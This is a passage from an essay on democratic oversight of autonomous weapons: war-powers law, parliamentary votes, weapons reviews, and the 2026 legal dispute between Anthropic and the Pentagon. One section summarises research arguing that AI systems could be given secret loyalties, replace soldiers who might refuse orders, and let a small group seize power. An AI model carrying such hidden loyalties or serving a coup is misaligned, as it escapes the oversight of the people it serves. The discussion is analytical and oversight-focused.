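| Boat strikes, 2025 | Boats could not reach American crews | Nobody was in harm's way |
| Iran, 2026 | 13 killed and hundreds injured by early May | Hostilities had ended with a ceasefire |

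The administration admitted that hostilities with Iran had begun on 28 February but told Congress on 1 May that they had ended with the ceasefire of 7 April. American ships were still blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian vessel. In June, both chambers passed a resolution against the war, but it lacked the force of law. In July, President Trump claimed that his renewed attacks were a new conflict with a new 60-day clock, according to *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (Office of Rep. Larson, 2026). The House then voted 214 to 208 to end the war, again without legal effect, and a Senate measure failed 47 to 49 (Michigan Public, *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*, 2026). Senators narrowly rejected another in September (Mascaro, *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war*, 2026).

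The deaths in Iran may have made it harder to deny that there were hostilities, but they did not make the War Powers Resolution's deadline effective. Remote weapons give a president another way to avoid the law, and the boat strikes are good evidence that a president will use it. That evidence does not prove that the strikes would have stopped if Americans had been at risk, because the administration could have tried another argument for continuing them.

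Congress could close this gap by redefining the trigger to cover any lethal attack by American forces or their weapons, whoever was in danger. *Just Security* also recommends a shorter deadline and an automatic end to funding. For autonomous weapons, the definition would need to cover a series of separate strikes, because presidents since Reagan have treated each round of fighting as a new incident that restarts the clock. A weapon that patrols for months and fires occasionally would suit that tactic well. Such a law would be fairly easy to draft, but it would probably need enough votes to override a veto, as in 1973.

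### Soldiers who refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power in Moscow. They needed the commandos of the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commandos refused, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader who can use machines instead does not risk such a refusal, unless someone has designed the machines to block such orders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, develop this worry into a general argument about advanced AI. In outline:

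1. Even dictators depend on other people, because armies need personnel and governments need officials.
2. Those people can refuse to cooperate, which limits what a leader can do.
3. AI systems could replace many of them, and could be loyal to a single person.
4. So a small group could seize power without wide support, even in an established democracy.

Davidson and colleagues describe two further dangers. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect, or a few people could gain exclusive access to systems that are especially useful for a coup. They are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. A loitering munition with a stored target profile is far less capable and could not do the work of government officials. But it could replace a soldier whose job was to shoot, so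 the part of their argument about replacing soldiers still applies.

Refusals are less likely to stop an illegal operation that needs fewer people. Suppose an operation needs all 20 of its people to comply, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that everyone complies is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If machines replace all but two of them, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. These figures are invented, and real refusals are not independent, because soldiers watch what others do. Commanders can also pick loyal units or replace someone who refuses.

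Fewer people also means fewer potential whistleblowers like Katharine Gun. Suchman suggests that people might refuse to deploy a weapon in an illegal war, but this check also weakens as fewer people are involved. This can happen without autonomous weapons, since decision-support software such as Maven already lets far fewer people do the same targeting work.

### How much restraint would be lost?

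Soldiers often obey unlawful orders. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. A few men refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the villagers, but most of the killing had already happened. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors removed him, and the army went in under other officers. Leaders know that refusal works when it spreads or when the person who refuses is hard to replace, as in Moscow.

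Soldiers can also threaten democracy. Many coups are led by officers who disobey an elected government, and those officers could not use weapons that operated only on lawful civilian orders. Whether autonomous weapons make a coup more or less likely therefore depends on who can command them and who can change that.

Designers could make machines refuse some orders more reliably than people do. For example, a weapon could require separate codes from the defence ministry and a court before firing inside its own country. In tests, language models have also recognised requests that obviously violated the law of war. Recognising that a whole war is illegal would be much harder, because lawyers disagree about which wars are legal and the machine would have only the information its commanders gave it. Armies may also be reluctant to program weapons to refuse orders if an enemy could trigger the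 refusal by deception.

If refusal is built into the software, every copy may refuse the same order, which is better than relying on one general to refuse. But whoever controls the updates could remove the refusal from every copy at once, a weakness that human refusal lacks. Giving several independent institutions a veto over updates would restore some of the need for cooperation. Leaving the decision to the manufacturer, however, would give a company a say in which orders an elected government could carry out. Jungherr and colleagues mention a public dispute of this kind in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to restrict military uses of its systems.

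Machines could also keep better records than soldiers do. A weapon could log who activated it, what target profile they chose and which warnings they overrode, and send copies to an inspector outside the chain of command. These records might deter an officer who expects to face a court, but they would do less to deter the leader of a coup, who would expect to control the courts if the coup succeeded.

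## What legislatures, courts and the public can control

A log of what a weapon did is useful for democratic control only if somebody outside the armed forces can read it, ask questions and act on the answers. In 2021 Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum proposed a framework for this, which they called comprehensive human oversight. It has three layers:

- The technical layer contains the controls in the weapon itself, such as a timer that destroys a loitering munition after 30 minutes.
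- The socio-technical layer covers how people and machines work together, including training and rules of engagement.
- The governance layer contains the institutions that set the rules and check that people follow them.

Each layer applies before, during and after a weapon's use, which makes nine boxes. For the farmland mission, the crew's training would go in the "before" box of the socio-technical layer, and a parliamentary inquiry into the farmer's death would go in the "after" box of the governance layer.

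Verdiesen and colleagues take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A person is accountable if they must explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and may face consequences. Newspapers and campaigners are a weak forum by this definition because they cannot impose a penalty. When Verdiesen and colleagues applied the framework to the controls that the Dutch armed forces used, they found a gap in independent outside oversight.

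Having a formal means of oversight does not guarantee much, though. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The defence minister told parliament that month that she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch strikes, although her ministry had already received reports of some. The public learned of the Dutch role from journalists in 2019. Parliament could question ministers throughout those four years, but it lacked the information to ask about Dutch responsibility for the deaths.

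For any institution that is supposed to control the use of force, we can ask whether it gets information, whether the information arrives in time, whether the institution can stop or change anything, and whether the people responsible face consequences.

### Voting before a deployment

Germany has one of the stricter systems. Its Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send armed forces into action abroad, and a 2005 act sets out the procedure. In Britain the government can legally decide alone, but since the 2003 Iraq vote a convention has developed that the House of Commons should debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency.

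| Question | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The government must state the task, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, capabilities, duration and cost | The government chooses what to publish |
| Time | Before the deployment, or promptly afterwards in an emergency | Usually before, unless the prime minister decides otherwise |
| Power | The Bundestag can refuse and can later recall the forces, but cannot amend the request | The Commons has no legal veto, though a government would find a defeat hard to ignore |
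| Consequences | The Constitutional Court can rule that the government acted unlawfully | Political only |

The British convention worked in August 2013, when the Commons rejected a motion on military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272. The prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the result, and Britain did not take part. But in August 2015 a British drone strike killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where the Commons had still not authorised military action. Cameron told MPs more than two weeks later and justified it as self-defence.

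In April 2018 Theresa May joined the United States and France in bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites without asking the Commons. Parliament was in recess and returned two days later. May argued that the operation depended on speed and secrecy. This was a reasonable argument against announcing the targets, but a weaker one against recalling Parliament, since governments had been openly discussing a response for several days. MPs could not stop the strikes because they debated them only after they were over.

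German law has a similar weakness. In 2015 the Constitutional Court held that the government did not need the Bundestag's approval for a short evacuation from Libya that had ended before members could vote, although it did have to inform them. Strikes by unmanned weapons can also end very quickly.

The German act is harder to avoid than the American law on "hostilities". It applies when German soldiers are involved in an armed operation or are likely to be, whether or not they are in danger. A drone crew safely in Germany would presumably be involved, as would anyone who launched an autonomous weapon. But the act's details are less well suited to machines. The Bundestag could infer little from a cap on the number of soldiers about how many weapons they may launch, so it would have to rely on the description of capabilities to learn that a mission included autonomous ones.

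The Bundestag has almost always agreed to the government's requests, probably partly because it defers to the government and partly because governments ask only for what they expect to get. Even so, the government must write down the area, duration and purpose of a mission, and critics can hold it to those terms. In Britain, by contrast, a prime minister who expects to lose a vote can avoid holding one.

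### Reports and weapons reviews

Legislatures vote on deployments after the government has bought its weapons. Congress has tried to monitor the earlier stage by requiring reports. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 also requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

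These duties inform Congress but give it no vote on changes to the directive. If the Pentagon relaxed the directive, the committees could learn of it a month after the change took effect. They could then hold hearings, refuse funding or write a stricter rule into the next year's act, but only if their members were willing. Voters learn nothing from a report that stays classified.

Legal reviews of new weapons are even more secret. Additional Protocol I requires them but does not require a state to publish the results or even show them to its own parliament. A government has good reason to withhold some of the contents. For example, a review might record that a munition cannot distinguish a certain decoy from a tank, which an enemy could exploit. But governments could publish, without much risk, the review procedure, the number of weapons that reviewers rejected or restricted, and the software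 changes that trigger a new review. A committee with security clearance could read the rest.

### What the House of Lords asked for

In 2023 a House of Lords committee examined this question for Britain in unusual depth. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee's report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, appeared on 1 December. The committee told the government to seek, establish and retain "public confidence and democratic endorsement" for AI, and especially for autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* (2023). It also wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions about these weapons. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, considered the conclusions hardly radical. The members also criticised official secrecy,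 which is more striking because, as Drone Wars UK noted, they came from the political and security establishment.

Ministers answered in February 2024, in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). They agreed with the general principles and turned down or softened most of the specific requests:

| What the committee wanted | What ministers answered |
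|---|---|
| An official definition of autonomous weapons "without further delay" | No. Campaigners might use it as the starting point for a ban |
| Annual figures for spending on military AI | Too hard to separate from the cost of whole programmes, but the ministry was exploring ways to give a better picture |
| Enough information for Parliament to scrutinise policy | Agreed, with classified matters shared through "appropriate mechanisms" |
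| Engagement with the public | The ministry consults experts and civil society, but does not usually consult or poll the public about defence |
| Proof that weapons reviews can deal with systems that keep learning | A material change could require a new review, with no stated threshold |
| Minutes and membership of the ministry's AI ethics panel | Agreed to publish |

Ministers' refusal to define autonomous weapons does the most damage to oversight. They said they opposed weapons without meaningful human control, but without an agreed definition, an MP who asks how many autonomous weapons Britain owns cannot get a useful answer. Ministers worried that a definition based on what a system *can* do might include weapons whose users never switch on the autonomous mode. That is a fair objection to using such a definition for a ban, but it is much less persuasive when the definition is for counting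 and reporting, which would not prohibit anything.

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, on a motion from the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, to "take note" of it, which does not oblige the government to do anything (Hansard (2024)). In November 2024 the ministry published the policy on dependable AI that it had promised, JSP 936. It makes named senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI in their parts of the organisation. This is an improvement, but the ministry wrote the policy, appoints the officers and can change both. The committee therefore obtained information and some better procedures, but it did not get Parliament a decision on any weapon.

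### After something has gone wrong

Inquiries tend to get the best information, but they get it last. The Iraq Inquiry read cabinet papers and secret intelligence that MPs had never seen, but it reported in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion and nine years after Tony Blair left office. It could not punish anyone. An inquiry into a single strike could be much faster if the weapon's records survive and the investigators have the right to demand them.

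Courts can impose consequences, but many judges avoid questions of war. In 2011 ten members of the US House of Representatives sued President Obama over the Libya campaign, and a federal judge dismissed the case because they had no standing. German judges are more willing to rule on such questions. In 2008 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have sought parliament's consent before it sent German crews on surveillance flights over Turkey during the Iraq war, but the ruling came five years after the flights.

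Courts are also one of the few places where the people under attack can be heard. Two Yemenis asked the German court to make Germany act against American drone strikes that relied on a US base at Ramstein. The court rejected their complaint in July 2025, but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if the case has a close enough link to German authority and involves a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. Very few victims will meet that test. Autonomous weapons would probably make it harder to meet, because victims would need technical evidence that only the attacker holds.

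Whistleblowers can reveal information that official channels conceal, but at great personal risk. Britain's Official Secrets Act of 1989 has no public interest defence, which is why Katharine Gun had to plan a defence of necessity. In 2020 the Law Commission, an official body that advises on legal reform, recommended adding such a public interest defence and creating an independent commissioner to receive complaints. In the United States, the former Air Force analyst Daniel Hale received a 45-month sentence in 2021 for leaking documents about drone strikes.

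A commissioner with access to secret programs would be especially useful for autonomous weapons. An engineer who finds that a target profile matches ambulances could report the problem to the commissioner before the weapon fires, without revealing the profile to the enemy. The commissioner would need the power to inform a parliamentary committee or suspend the weapon's use, because otherwise the complaint could go back to the people who had ignored it.

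### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, argued over limits on autonomous weapons. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see what the department did with the model. The limits also do not seem to have covered software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, so an officer could have reviewed a list of targets for twenty seconds and approved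 it without breaching them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, with a four-page memorandum as the government's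 entire written justification.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, had denied it a fair process and had misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries.
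- In Washington, the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that a supply chain risk does not require bad intent, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology industry association, had filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

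On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still awaiting a decision on 20 November (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Both sides based arguments on the unpredictability of models like Claude. Anthropic cited it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. At the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that unpredictability, together with the government's lack of trust in the vendor, was reason enough to exclude Claude altogether (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). But if unpredictability makes a model too risky to buy from a distrusted supplier, it should also be a concern when the government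 trusts the supplier.

### A company, the executive or a legislature?

Neither court decided who should set limits on autonomous weapons. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so even if Anthropic won completely, the government could still buy a model without such limits. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

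The case for letting companies set limits is that they know their products. A manufacturer that has tested a model and thinks it will misidentify people should say so, and should be free not to sell it for identifying them. But Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon respected its terms. Nobody elected it, and it could drop its limits at any time. The public often cannot read such terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with AI companies.

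Hegseth said that the "Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" should decide the fate of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the same case more calmly. It argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter its technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

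The government's best evidence on this point was a meeting in December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page memorandum, said Anthropic had told officials that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage terms. Still, an officer who has to telephone a supplier during an attack is in a bad position, and a democracy has no reason to want the supplier to make the decision.

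This is a strong objection to control by a company, but it does not show that the executive should decide alone. The "all lawful uses" clause is only as strict as the law, and American law contains few specific limits on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so a use can breach it without being illegal. Hegseth mentioned the American people, but they could not vote on the clause, and most of the negotiation took place in private emails.

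A legislature is better placed to set the outer limits. A statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, survive a change of president, and go through public debate. It could, for instance, prohibit autonomous weapons that search for people and require a report each time an official waives a review. Commanders would still decide how to use permitted weapons in a particular place, and companies could still refuse to sell a product they considered unreliable. Congress may not pass such a law, and a president could veto it. That is a reason to press Congress to act, but it does not give a company's terms of service democratic authority in the meantime.

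### Secrecy, speed and expertise

Governments usually give one of three reasons for keeping these decisions to themselves, and secrecy is the most serious. The Lords committee warned that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability" and pointed out that Parliament has established ways of handling sensitive information. Those procedures do not always work. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members may see secret material, investigated the drone strike on Reyaad Khan. Its 2017 report concluded that he had posed a serious threat, but complained that the government had withheld important documents, including those showing what officials had told ministers before the strike. Members with clearance therefore need a legal right to the documents, and some way to tell the public when they do not get them.

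Secrecy is also easier to justify for some facts than others. Publishing the signals a munition responds to could help an enemy deceive it, but publishing how many people it killed, or the rank of the officer who approved its use, seldom would, especially after a delay.

Decisions about which weapons to develop and which targets to allow take months or years, so legislatures have time to review them, even though strikes happen too fast for a vote on each one. Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged drafts from early December to early March, long enough for a committee hearing. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges to manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". That deference may be sensible for a few weeks, but in a country often at war it could postpone review indefinitely.

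Ministries, like parliaments, are short of AI expertise. The Lords committee found that the Ministry of Defence paid AI specialists around half of what private companies offered. Legislators can leave the detailed understanding of a model to experts, but they need access to experts who are independent of both the ministry and the manufacturer. Much of the information those experts would need already exists. Judge Lin's order describes how the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. A legislature could require testers to also send their results to a committee or an audit office.

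Judges can do something similar without military expertise. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that courts should defer to officials who have used their expertise, not to those who merely invoke it. Some signs of the difference appear in the written record. For example, on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a national security risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."
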